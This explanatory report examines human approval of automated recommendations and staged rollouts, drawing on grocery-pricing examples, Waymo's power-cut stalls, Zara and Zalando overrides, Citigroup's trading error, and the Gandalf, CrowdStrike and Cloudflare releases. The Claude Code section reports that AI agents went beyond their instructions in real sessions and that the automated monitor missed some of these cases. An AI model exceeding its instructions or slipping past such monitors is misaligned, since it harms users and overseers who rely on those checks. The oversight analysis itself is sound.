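Suppose the grocery chain's software makes 50 recommendations per store per day, covering prices, orders and staffing, for a total of 30,000 across 600 stores. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them all would take 250 hours a day, or more than 31 people working eight hours without a break. Reviewing only the riskiest 2% would take five hours, which one person could do.

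If the chain sent 35% of its recommendations to people for review, as GuardedAct did, it would need 87.5 reviewer-hours a day. A share that is manageable for one application with occasional faults can be far too large for a chain that makes decisions all day.

Choosing "the riskiest 2%" has the same flaw as GuardedAct's score, because it compares recommendations only with each other. On a normal day, 600 recommendations might deserve review. If a bad supplier file raises that number to 3,000, the reviewer still sees 600, and the other 2,400 go through. A fixed threshold would hold back all 3,000, but they would take 25 hours to review, so the chain has to decide in advance whether those not reviewed in time wait or go ahead.

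Some of this work is unnecessary, because when the software proposes the same price for every store, the reviewer has only one decision to make instead of 600. In the extreme case where all 50 recommendations are the same in every store, the chain could spend ten minutes on each and still finish in just over eight hours. Grouping identical recommendations also shows their total effect. The $2 price would go to the top of the list as a single entry that puts $54,000 an hour at risk, rather than appearing as 600 entries of $90 an hour each.

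These sums say only whether there is time to look. How often people notice an error when they do look is a separate question.

### When every car asks at once

Average workload figures also don't show how heavy the load gets in the worst hour, such as when requests from Waymo's robotaxis backed up during the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025. Waymo's (2026) filing in response to questions from California's Public Utilities Commission gives a much fuller account than the company's first statement.

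Some traffic lights were out by noon, but Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above normal and answers began to take longer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo stresses that not all of the stops happened at dark traffic lights, since some cars were stuck in traffic or behind another vehicle. It does not say how many cars were waiting for an answer.

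The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* gives a harsher account. It reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, which matches Waymo's remaining 4%, and that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. Its figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis can't be right if only 829 were in the area, and probably counts each stop as a separate car.

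Callers trying to report blocked streets on Waymo's telephone line for emergency crews had to wait in a queue, as the cars did. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the line 31 times and that one caller waited 53 minutes.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that remote staff only give advice, which the car can use or reject. But when a car waits at an intersection until it receives the advice, the advice works as an approval gate, because the car does not proceed without it. Blocking a price change until someone approves it is usually safe, because the old price stays in place. A car that stops in an intersection blocks the street, so an approval gate also needs a safe state for the system to stay in while it waits.

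In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The number on duty in December may have been different. One person for every 43 cars can be plenty on an ordinary afternoon, when few cars request help at once. But if 700 cars requested help at the same moment and each answer took 30 seconds, 70 people would need five minutes to reply to them all, assuming no other requests came in.

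Outsiders can't easily check how much spare capacity such companies have. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies, including Waymo, answered a senator's questions about their remote staff, but none disclosed how often those staff step in.

Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called it an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and said the company should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. Waymo's own timetable supports his criticism that it acted too late. The company could have tracked the number of waiting requests minute by minute as a warning, and it has since added an alert for sudden rises.

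Waymo staff can also now mark a whole area as having a power cut, so cars there don't need to request confirmation at dark traffic lights, as the company's director of product management explained in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). One decision replaces hundreds of separate requests, much as the grocery chain could review one price for 600 stores. But if someone marks the wrong area, every car there will act on the same mistake, so this decision should get far more than 30 seconds of review.

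## How well people catch a wrong recommendation

A manager may approve a wrong price even when she has enough time to review it. She can also replace a good price with a worse one. The value of a human approver is therefore the loss she prevents by stopping bad recommendations, minus the profit she loses by overruling good ones and the cost of her time.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it enough. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to follow one even when it is better than the person's own judgment. Retailers' records mostly reveal aversion, because they show overrides but don't distinguish careful approvals from those given without reading the recommendation.

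### When managers overrule the software

An American car-parts retailer used an AI tool to flag slow-selling products for removal from individual stores. The company's buyers rejected more than half of the tool's recommendations and kept the products on the shelves. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) tested whether the buyers were right. For 12 months, the retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others, chosen at random. Across more than 30,000 products, the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

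For new products, however, the overrides raised profitability by more than 23%, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). A new part has no sales history for a forecast to use. Car dealers do the early repairs, while the cars are under warranty, and they get their parts from the manufacturers, so the buyers could ask their contacts there what was selling. They had no such advantage with mature and declining products, which were the vast majority, and their overrides on those products lost money.

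Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, found a similar split. Its software forecasts demand for each product at 15 possible discounts and picks one for each country. Managers can then order a deeper discount. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which Zalando blocked some of these overrides and kept the software's price.

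In the first experiment, which lasted 15 days and covered about 33,000 products, Zalando blocked only the overrides that its forecasts ranked in the worse half. It sold 65% fewer of the affected products, but its profit on them rose by 237%. The later experiment covered about 650,000 products for 13 days and blocked every override. This had no significant effect on profit overall, but blocking the overrides that the forecasts ranked in the better half reduced profit.

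The managers follow fashion closely and may see a trend before it appears in the sales data. But they set the same discount in every country, while the software sets a different one for each, so a manager's bad override can affect as many countries as a bad forecast by the software. The experiments were also short. Deep discounts clear stock, and two weeks of profit figures don't include what Zalando would later lose on unsold clothes.

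Supermarket managers may overrule an order because the software doesn't account for part of their work. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (2010) examined 19,417 combinations of product and store in one chain and found that managers consistently changed the automated order advice. It suggests that the managers' incentives may differ from the system's goal of minimising costs, or that they may think the advice is poor. In either case, repeated overrides are worth investigating because they may point to a cost the software leaves out.

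### Old habits at Zara

For end-of-season sales, Zara's software forecasts demand and recommends the prices that should bring in the most revenue. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, it raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara then offered the software to managers elsewhere and let them overrule its prices. Their pay depended on revenue, so the company expected them to follow the recommendations.

*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studied Zara's winter sale of 2010 in 56 countries. Managers followed 61.0% of the software's pricing recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% where franchisees ran them. Managers often cut prices that the software had recommended leaving alone.

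Before the software arrived, managers cut prices whenever the stock looked likely to outlast the sale, and they seem to have kept doing so. In countries with Zara's own stores, each extra week the stock was likely to last raised the probability of an override by 2.3%. The old rule can lose revenue, because a shop can earn more by selling fewer coats at a higher price. It feels sensible because managers can see the leftover coats but not the lost revenue.

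When managers of Zara's own stores had more prices to set, they overruled the software more often, apparently returning to their old method to save effort. Franchise managers with more prices to set showed a weak tendency to accept more of its recommendations. A busy reviewer may therefore do whatever is easiest, whether that is using an old method or approving the recommendation.

The study doesn't calculate how much each override gained or lost. The pilot suggests many lost money, but a manager who knew about a local holiday might have been right to ignore the forecast.

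### Too many hotel prices

The University of Salzburg's *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers* reports that hotel managers also struggled to adjust room prices because they received so many recommendations. If a manager does nothing, yesterday's price stays in place, so a manager can reject good advice without deciding to.

The delay can also distort the advice. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2026), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, modelled a manager for whom every price change takes effort, and software that allows for this in its recommendations. In their model, the recommendations become biased and the manager sets worse prices. For example, if a manager ignores any change smaller than $10, software designed to influence the final price might recommend a rise of $10 when the best rise is $6. A reviewer who takes the recommendation as the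 software's best estimate would be misled, even though the software is working as designed.

### The rare day that a profit trial misses

These studies compare people with software that works normally. They provide little evidence on whether a manager would catch a mislabeled supplier file, because a trial lasting two weeks, or even a year, may not include one. The car-parts buyers reduced profit on ordinary days, but they might still have been valuable on a day when the tool flagged every brake pad in the country.

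Suppose the pricing manager at the invented grocery chain replaces 100 sound prices a day with slightly worse ones, and each replacement costs the chain $40. That comes to $1.46 million a year. Stopping the $2 price before it reaches the tills saves $216,000, if the chain would otherwise have taken four hours to notice it. The manager would have to catch about seven such errors a year to cover the cost of her adjustments, before counting her salary.

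The chain could let the manager stop any price, which leaves yesterday's price in place, but let her enter a different one only for products where she is likely to know something the software doesn't, such as new ones. The car-parts and Zalando results both support this kind of division. Zalando's forecasts could also identify which overrides were likely to lose money, so software can check the manager's prices too.

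### Automation bias in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can include the failures that field trials miss, because the researchers decide when the automation breaks. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, combined 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people coped worse when it failed. They were most likely to cope worse when the automation moved from analysing information to selecting the action, for example from forecasting demand to proposing a price.

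A plausible reason is that choosing an action forces a person to think about the evidence. If the grocery chain's manager sees a cost of $1.50 and has to set the price herself, she may question the $1.50, because last week the cost was $15. If she only has to approve a recommended price of $2, she doesn't need to work anything out.

People's trust in software varies with the setting. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's review of earlier research cites experiments in which people preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's even when the algorithm was wrong, and others in which people avoided algorithms, especially for subjective tasks or in uncertain conditions. It also cites a study in which workers relied more on algorithmic recommendations when they had more to do. A chain therefore can't assume that its managers will be too trusting or too suspicious, and the same manager may shift from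 one to the other as the workload changes.

### What users of AI agents approve

The largest recent figures come from software development, where programmers use AI agents to edit files and run commands. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked for permission before each action that could change something. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. In August 2026, its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported 97%.

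These percentages count only requests that somebody saw. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62% of users had used that mode or told the software not to ask again about a type of command. About half of the active users of the command-line version had written standing rules that automatically approved certain commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything.

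Users also hand over more control as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a February 2026 Anthropic study. New users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of steps compared with about 5% for new users.

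Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. Beginners approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. Letting the agent run is reasonable when it is editing code in a folder with a saved copy, but it would be a poor way to approve prices at noon, because a customer may have paid before anyone interrupts.

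Growing trust may explain only part of the change. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) points out that Claude Code required manual approval by default, so some of the rise may come from users who always wanted the agent to act more independently and gradually found the setting that allows it. People who disliked the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

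### Why 97% doesn't prove carelessness

If 97% of requests are sound, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of all requests, and so does someone who rejects 3% at random without reading any. The table shows three invented reviewers who each receive 1,000 requests.

| Reviewer | Bad requests received | Bad requests rejected | Sound requests rejected | Approval rate | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
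| Reads everything and is always right | 30 | 30 | 0 | 97% | 0 |
| Rejects at random | 30 | 1 | 29 | 97% | 29 |
| Reads a few, in a riskier system | 100 | 20 | 10 | 97% | 80 |

Counting refusals is a useful first look at a review process, but it doesn't distinguish between these three people. The chain needs the catch rate, the share of bad requests that a reviewer stops. Measuring it requires knowing which requests were bad, and the easiest way to know that is to plant bad requests.

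Anthropic studied whether 1,053 paid testers would refuse a dangerous permission request while working on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to show a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could run, whatever the tester clicked. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the request.

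Testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session. They stopped about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people. Those who got through that many requests may have been quicker to click from the start, though fatigue is the more obvious explanation for the drop.

The result is bad, but a pricing manager wouldn't necessarily miss 86% of bad prices. The testers had no customers or systems of their own to protect, so they may well have read less carefully, and a price is easier to judge than a computer command. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it was about to make an automated check the default in place of these requests.

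The company's data on real use point the same way, though less firmly. Among sessions its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those under the automated check. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so different kinds of work could account for part of the gap.

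Users do push back when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, rejecting it 39% of the time. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than caught errors, but people who reject plans that often are evidently reading them. A plan arrives once, before the work begins, and describes something the user cares about, whereas a permission request interrupts the work and concerns only one line of it.

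### Testing a reviewer with false prices

The grocery chain could run a similar test on its own approval screen. It would occasionally add a false price to the manager's list, record whether she stopped it, and remove it before it reached the tills. The false prices should include a few at $17 as well as obvious ones at $2, since the fixed limits will usually catch the latter without her.

Small tests are easy to overinterpret. If she catches 8 out of 10 false prices, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%, at 95% confidence. If she catches 40 out of 50, the range narrows to 67–89%. Planting 50 errors in an afternoon would soon make her start looking for them. Planting one or two a week would take longer but better measure how she normally works.

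### Citigroup's 711 warnings

A trading error at Citigroup shows what can happen when a person faces hundreds of warnings at once. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader at the bank's London-based subsidiary set out to sell a group of European shares worth US$58 million. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) later fined the subsidiary a total of about £62 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes the events, and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives further details.

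The order screen had one field for the value of the sale and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth about US$7,700, so the order came to US$444 billion across 349 stocks.

The trader did check the amount, but in a field that was wrong. That field should have shown the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

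At 08:56 a single pop-up listed 711 warnings. Only 18 were visible at a time, so reading them all meant going through 40 screens. According to the PRA, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft blocks that a trader could override. The warning about the total size of the order was at the bottom. It showed no amount, only a note that the software couldn't find one because market data was missing.

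The pop-up had two buttons, one to cancel everything and one to override all the soft warnings. The trader overrode them without scrolling down. The hard blocks removed US$248 billion of the order. A final confirmation then showed what was left, about US$196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

Citigroup's trading program divided the order into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day, which probably saved the bank from a far larger loss. Automatic controls suspended much of the order once selling began. At 09:07 the trader noticed a strange figure in a different system, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the rest of the order at 09:10. By then Citigroup had sold US$1.4 billion of shares, and one broad index of European shares had fallen to just over 4% below its previous close. The error cost the bank US$48 million.

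A person made the mistake and the software, which used no AI, warned about it, so this wasn't a case of trusting a bad recommendation. But like any approver, the trader had to decide whether an action should go ahead after seeing the system's information about it. The software displayed hundreds of minor warnings as prominently as the one that mattered, and let the trader dismiss them all with one click.

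It is harder to explain why the trader accepted the final confirmation, a short screen showing a total more than 3,000 times the intended one. By then the trader had seen what looked like the right number and dismissed one pop-up. A preview of the total effect, such as the $54,000 an hour on the grocery chain's approval screen, is still useful, but a reviewer who thinks the checking is finished may not read it.

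### Clearer screens

Human review can still be useful. Its defenders can fairly argue that Citigroup's pop-up was terrible and that people would do better with a good one.

Zara's experience gives this reply some support. The company began displaying the revenue that its software was trying to maximise, which made no significant difference. It then added a reference point so that managers could tell whether a figure was good or bad. With both changes, franchise managers followed the recommendations 9.5 percentage points more often than before, and Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca report that overall revenue rose too. Showing a number seems to help only if the reader can compare it with something. The grocery chain's screen should therefore show yesterday's $20 beside today's $2.

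But managers can follow more recommendations without catching more errors. A screen that builds trust in good prices could also build trust in the $2 price. A chain that redesigns its approval screen should plant errors before and after the change to see how many its managers catch, and not just count how many recommendations they accept.

Citigroup's quickest fixes relied less on the trader's attention. Within eleven days, the bank had added a hard limit of US$4 billion on the total value of an order and cut its limit for each stock from US$2 billion to US$250 million. Its New York desk had limited total order value since 2013, and the FCA concluded that such a limit in London would have prevented the incident.

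People still have to catch errors that fall below a fixed limit. The trader's intended order was for US$58 million, so an order ten times too large would be well under the new limit on the total. Citigroup had a soft warning at US$100 million for such orders, and it would work much better if it appeared alone and showed the amount.

### Fewer requests

The decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test suggests that reviewers would catch more if they had fewer requests. But fewer requests alone might not help much, because the testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early in their sessions. Nobody in the test received a deliberately shortened list, so it doesn't show how well people would do with, say, five clearly explained requests a day.

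An automated check can shorten the list of actions a user is asked to approve. In August 2026, Anthropic made one such check the default for many users. An AI model reviews each proposed action, allows the safe ones and blocks the risky ones. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. If the model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the software goes back to asking the user.

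This check blocked 89% of the commands planted for the testers. It did somewhat worse in an earlier test on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic reported that it missed 17% of those, though with so few cases the true figure could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work hasn't necessarily agreed to let it erase the history.

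The check also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from ordinary work, nearly all of them presumably harmless. If a check on the grocery chain's 30,000 daily recommendations had the same false alarm rate, it would hold back 120 sound ones a day, which a person could review in an hour at 30 seconds each. The catch rate and the false alarm rate would both need measuring again on price recommendations, because Anthropic designed and tested its check for computer commands.

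Anthropic still recommends that users review an agent's actions themselves when these involve high-stakes changes to live systems. This is compatible with the poor results from its testers if the reviewer sees only a few such changes and has time to study each one. A company would have to test whether people actually review them carefully.

### A second reviewer

If two reviewers each catch half of all bad prices and their misses are independent, together they catch 75%. As with two models, the gain is smaller if the reviewers tend to miss the same prices. It can disappear if each reads less carefully because the other is there.

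Anthropic's figures allow a rough test of whether a person and a program tend to miss the same commands. The automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 planted commands. If the testers had been equally likely to catch any command, they would have stopped about 16 of those 116, but they stopped only six. Adding them to the automated check would have raised the combined catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. A better human reviewer would add more, but only by catching what the program misses. The grocery chain should therefore ask its manager about information the software doesn't have, such as a recall or a rival's closing sale, rather than have her redo its calculations.

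Zalando and Citigroup both had a second human reviewer, though neither set out to test one. At Zalando, pricing managers approve the discounts that other managers propose. They approve them in batches that can contain thousands of products, and check only whether the overall discount level fits the country's budget. Huelden and colleagues describe no approval decisions for individual products, so a single absurd price could easily get through.

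Citigroup had two teams that monitored trading in real time. The team that usually covered the trader's desk was on leave that morning, and its replacements received 284 alerts about the order but didn't escalate them. When the market fell, the replacements phoned other trading desks and read the news to find out why. The other team's system had filtered out most of the relevant alerts. That team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no answer, and followed up four hours later.

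## Releasing a change to a few sites first

If every reviewer misses the $2 price, the grocery chain can still limit the damage by not sending it to all 600 stores at once. In a staged rollout, a company releases a change to a few sites first, and to the rest only if no problems appear there. Engineers call the first group the canary, after the birds miners used to detect gas. The chain can stop the rollout if somebody notices the price's effects in the first few stores, even if nobody recognised beforehand that the price was wrong.

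### Six stores, then sixty

The chain first tries the new price in a canary, a small group of, say, six stores. The other 594 keep the old price and serve as a comparison group. Without that group, the chain couldn't tell whether a drop in takings was due to the new price or to something else, such as a snowstorm.

Before the release, somebody also has to decide what to measure, how long to wait and which result will stop the rollout, because people who have worked on a change for weeks can usually find a reason to ignore a bad number. Cloudflare requires each team that runs a service to define the measures of success and failure, the rollout plan and the steps to take if the release fails. Some teams wait longer between stages, and others tolerate fewer errors even if that means more false alarms.

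When the wait is over, the chain extends the new price to more stores, pauses the rollout, or returns to the old price. A pause leaves the new price in place while someone investigates, so six stores with the $2 price would keep losing a combined $540 an hour.

Suppose the chain waits four hours at each stage:

| Stage | Stores with the $2 price | Loss during the stage | Total loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|
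| First four hours | 6 | $2,160 | $2,160 |
| Next four hours | 60 | $21,600 | $23,760 |
| First four hours after full release | 600 | $216,000 | $239,760 |

Releasing the wrong price everywhere at once and catching it after four hours would cost the chain $216,000. Catching it in the first stage would save 99% of that, and in the second stage 89%. If both stages miss it, the chain loses slightly more than it would have without them, because some stores have had the wrong price for longer.

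Staging also delays good changes. If a correct price change earns each store an extra $1 an hour, the eight-hour delay costs the chain $4,536. Catching the $2 price in the first stage saves $213,840, so staging pays for itself only if at least one change in 48 is that bad. A well-run chain should make such mistakes far less often. With one-hour stages, staging breaks even at about one bad change in 190, provided an hour is long enough to notice the error. The chain could keep the long waits for changes that can do the most harm, such as a new version of the pricing model, and release routine price changes faster.

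### What six stores can't show

Sales go up and down anyway, and this can hide the effect of a bad change. Suppose daily sales typically vary by 20% from store to store (one standard deviation). If m stores have the new price and the rest don't, the smallest drop the chain can reliably see in one day is about:

smallest drop = 2.8 × 20% × √(1/m + 1/(600 − m))

The square root shrinks as the canary grows toward half the chain, because random variation averages out. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5% of harmless changes, and 0.84, which gives the chain an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of that size.

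Waiting longer helps too. If each day's variation is independent of the last, the smallest visible drop falls with the square root of the number of days:

| Stores in the canary | One day | One week | Four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 23% | 8.7% | 4.3% |
| 60 | 7.6% | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| 300 | 4.6% | 1.7% | 0.9% |

The choice of measure can matter more than the number of stores or the length of the wait. If a store takes in $5,000 an hour, the $2 price reduces that by $90, or 1.8%. A test in six stores wouldn't reliably detect such a small drop in total revenue, even over four weeks, but it would easily detect the 90% drop in revenue from the product itself.

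The $17 price that passed all the fixed limits is harder to catch. If customers buy the same number of packs, it cuts takings from the product by 15%. A one-day trial in six stores has only a 45% chance of detecting that drop, but a three-day trial would detect it reliably. If the lower price attracts 18% more buyers, takings hardly change, so measuring them would not reveal the error. Profit per pack would still reveal it, but only if the chain takes the cost from the supplier's invoice rather than the faulty file.

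The chain can also compare each store with its own usual sales for that day of the week. Some stores are always busier than others, and waiting longer doesn't average out those differences. If this comparison cut the variation from 20% to 5%, the chain could detect a 5.7% drop in one day with six stores, which is a smaller drop than it could detect with 60 stores without the comparison.

Adding more measures creates more false alarms. With 20 independent measures, each with a 5% false alarm rate, 64% of harmless changes would trigger at least one alarm. Acting only on differences of more than four standard deviations would almost eliminate false alarms, but with six stores the chain could then reliably detect only drops of about 40% or more.

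### Gandalf: which release caused the fault?

Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, had to solve this problem for hundreds of releases at once. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that watches these releases and stops the bad ones. It uses statistics and machine learning, but no language model.

A release at Azure goes through three early environments (stage, canary and pilot), then a lightly used region, a busier one and finally the other regions in two halves. Azure had more than 300 releases a day, and about 45% of its clusters (groups of machines) received several on the same day. Machines also fail for unrelated reasons, such as bad hardware, so when errors rise, somebody has to work out which release, if any, caused them.

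Gandalf forecasts how often each type of error should occur from the past 30 days of data, and flags anything more than four standard deviations from the forecast. It then uses timing to link errors to releases. An error counts against every release that reached the same machine before it, and in favour of any release that arrived afterwards, because a release can't cause an error that was already there. Errors in the first hour after a release count the most.

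It also checks where the error occurred, and rules out a release unless at least 80% of the machines with the error had received it. Finally, a classifier trained on past releases decides whether the damage is wide enough to stop the rollout. A fast version of this analysis uses data from the hour before and after each release and reaches a decision in about five minutes. A slower version covers 30 days and takes about three hours.

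During 2018, Gandalf detected 155 critical failures in software on the machines that host customers' programs, and no bad release caused a serious outage on those machines. It stopped 99.2% of the suspicious releases before they reached production. About 8% of its alarms were false. Releases took less than half as long to complete, partly because managers had to collect fewer approvals by email.

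For the services that manage those machines, Gandalf raised 39 alarms, two of which were false, and missed two real problems. Li and colleagues report a recall of 99.8%, but recall normally means the share of real problems caught, which would be 37 out of 39, or about 95%, still a good result. The higher figure seems to be based on all of the more than 1,200 releases that Gandalf judged, most of which were fine.

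People could overrule Gandalf, and in one case they were wrong to do so. Gandalf stopped a release in the canary regions because of errors in a different component. The team believed from experience that the errors were unrelated to the release, so the release manager overrode the decision. Gandalf stopped the release again in the pilot regions, and the team investigated and found that its own change had caused the errors.

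In a later account, Microsoft describes Gandalf as the default check on releases in many Azure services.

### Azure Front Door: a fault after the checks

Some faults take longer to appear than a company waits before expanding a release. In one release that Gandalf caught, an installation script had overlooked one version of the hardware. Machines began to crash between 24 and 72 hours after receiving the update, so a one-hour wait would not have revealed the fault.

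The bad settings that brought down Azure Front Door on 29 October 2025 also passed their checks, because the servers reported success before the task that crashed had run. According to Tiwari and colleagues, the system then saved those settings as its "last known good" copy. The disruption lasted nearly nine hours, according to InfoQ (2025). Azure Front Door has its own protection system for settings, so this was not necessarily a failure of Gandalf. The published account does not attribute the bad settings or the crash to AI.

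Microsoft added more stages and longer waits, which increased the time a customer's change takes to reach every location from 5–10 minutes to about 45. Where a company can do it, making a fault appear sooner is better than waiting for it. Microsoft's more useful repair did this by making the servers finish all their processing before they report success, so this kind of crash should now appear within ten seconds at each stage.

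Microsoft also added a process called Food Taster to every server. It loads new settings before the live processes do and serves no customers, so if the settings crash it, the live processes never receive them. In a January 2026 drill, engineers sent it deliberately faulty settings. Tiwari and colleagues report that it crashed as intended, the system halted the update within about five seconds, and the drill affected no customer traffic. By March, with these repairs in place, Microsoft had cut the release time to about 20 minutes.

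A grocery chain could do something similar by first loading each night's price list into a spare copy of the till software. This would catch a list that crashes the tills, but it would miss the $2 price, because that loads without error.

### CrowdStrike: no canary at all

The file that CrowdStrike released in July 2024 crashed Windows computers soon after they received it. Releasing it to a few computers first would probably have revealed this within minutes, but CrowdStrike didn't do that for such files. That September, senior vice president Adam Meyers told a U.S. House hearing that the company released 10 to 12 of these updates a day and sent them to all customers "in one session". When asked, he said that AI had not decided to launch the update and that the release was part of a standard process.

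Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. Many of the affected devices ran critical services, so airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations and some emergency call systems stopped working. Congressman Eric Swalwell cited an estimate by the insurance company Parametrix that the incident caused $5.4 billion in losses.

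If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of those devices first, about 85,000 would have crashed, which would still have been a serious incident. Withdrawing the file after 78 minutes protected only computers that had not yet received it. At first, staff had to repair the crashed ones by hand, and it took until 29 July for about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows software to be back online.

The underlying fault was in software that CrowdStrike had released in stages in February, almost five months earlier. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why nothing went wrong then. The early files that used the new feature allowed any value in the 21st field, so the software never had to read that field. The July file was the first to require a particular value, and the software crashed because the field didn't exist.

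Releasing the July file in stages would have revealed the fault, but releasing the software in stages could not have, because nothing triggered the fault until that file arrived. The Google Cloud code passed a regional rollout for the same reason. The earlier files may even have made matters worse, because CrowdStrike lists their success among its reasons for releasing the July file. A company can partly guard against this by supplying the triggering input itself in tests, and CrowdStrike now tests every field with specific values.

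It also releases these files in stages, first within the company, then to customers who choose early access, and then to everyone else. Customers can delay an update or refuse it, and Meyers told Congress that CrowdStrike can't override their choice. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that customers can set different schedules for test machines, ordinary workstations and critical systems, or stay on a particular version. A customer who waits is safer from a bad update but goes longer without protection against the newest attacks.

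Swalwell pointed out that another security company, Symantec, had already started releasing its updates gradually after a faulty one crashed computers in 2007. Microsoft (2025) now requires security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor the results, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) recommends phased rollouts and canaries.

### Cloudflare: settings take the slow route

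Cloudflare made a similar change after its outages in late 2025. It announced on 1 May 2026 that it had finished the work, which included a new internal system called Snapstone. Snapstone packages a settings change, releases it gradually, monitors the results and automatically reverses the change if they look bad. It can handle a data file, such as the list of features that caused the November outage, or a single on-off switch.

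Cloudflare's teams could release settings in stages before Snapstone, but each had to do much of the work itself. A shared system makes releasing in stages the easy option. This probably matters more than the details of the monitoring, because a team in a hurry tends to use whatever already works.

Cloudflare has also begun to run separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. For example, Workers, which runs customers' own programs on Cloudflare's network, has a copy that serves only customers on free plans, and changes go there first. The least critical groups receive updates sooner and more often, while the most critical ones receive them more slowly. Cloudflare started more than 50 of these releases in one seven-day period, often with several under way at once.

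Separate copies limit the damage from a crash in a way that staging alone doesn't. If a change crashes the free customers' copy, the paying customers' copy keeps running, whereas a crash on a shared server could affect both. However, when releases overlap, engineers again have to work out which one caused a fault, which is the problem Gandalf was built to solve.

Cloudflare says the bad feature file from November would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. That is plausible because the file caused crashes almost immediately. It is less clear how well the system would detect a file that loads normally but makes the bot scores slightly worse.

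Safety improvements also need a canary release, because they can contribute to outages themselves. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) notes that a smaller outage during this period began partly with a change meant to improve reliability.

### Is it fair to the first sites?

The six canary stores take a risk that protects the other 594. Suppose the chain stages 500 changes a year, one in 100 is as bad as the $2 price, and the chain catches each bad one after four hours. If the same six stores always go first, each of them loses $1,800 a year, whereas drawing six stores at random each time reduces the loss to an average of $18 a year for each of the 600 stores.

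Even the permanent canary stores are no worse off with staging, because without it every store would lose $1,800. But they get none of the benefit, and managers whose bonuses depend on profit could reasonably object. Head office can fix this by rotating the canary or by leaving these losses out of the managers' results. It should also test changes as carefully as it would without a canary. If it tests less because the canary limits the damage, the first stores will be worse off than they would be without staging.

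CrowdStrike lets its customers choose whether to be in the group that receives changes first. The Record's *CrowdStrike tells Congress of two process changes to address July outage incident* (2024) describes this group as "essentially serving as guinea pigs", but these customers also get new protection sooner and can leave if they dislike the risk.

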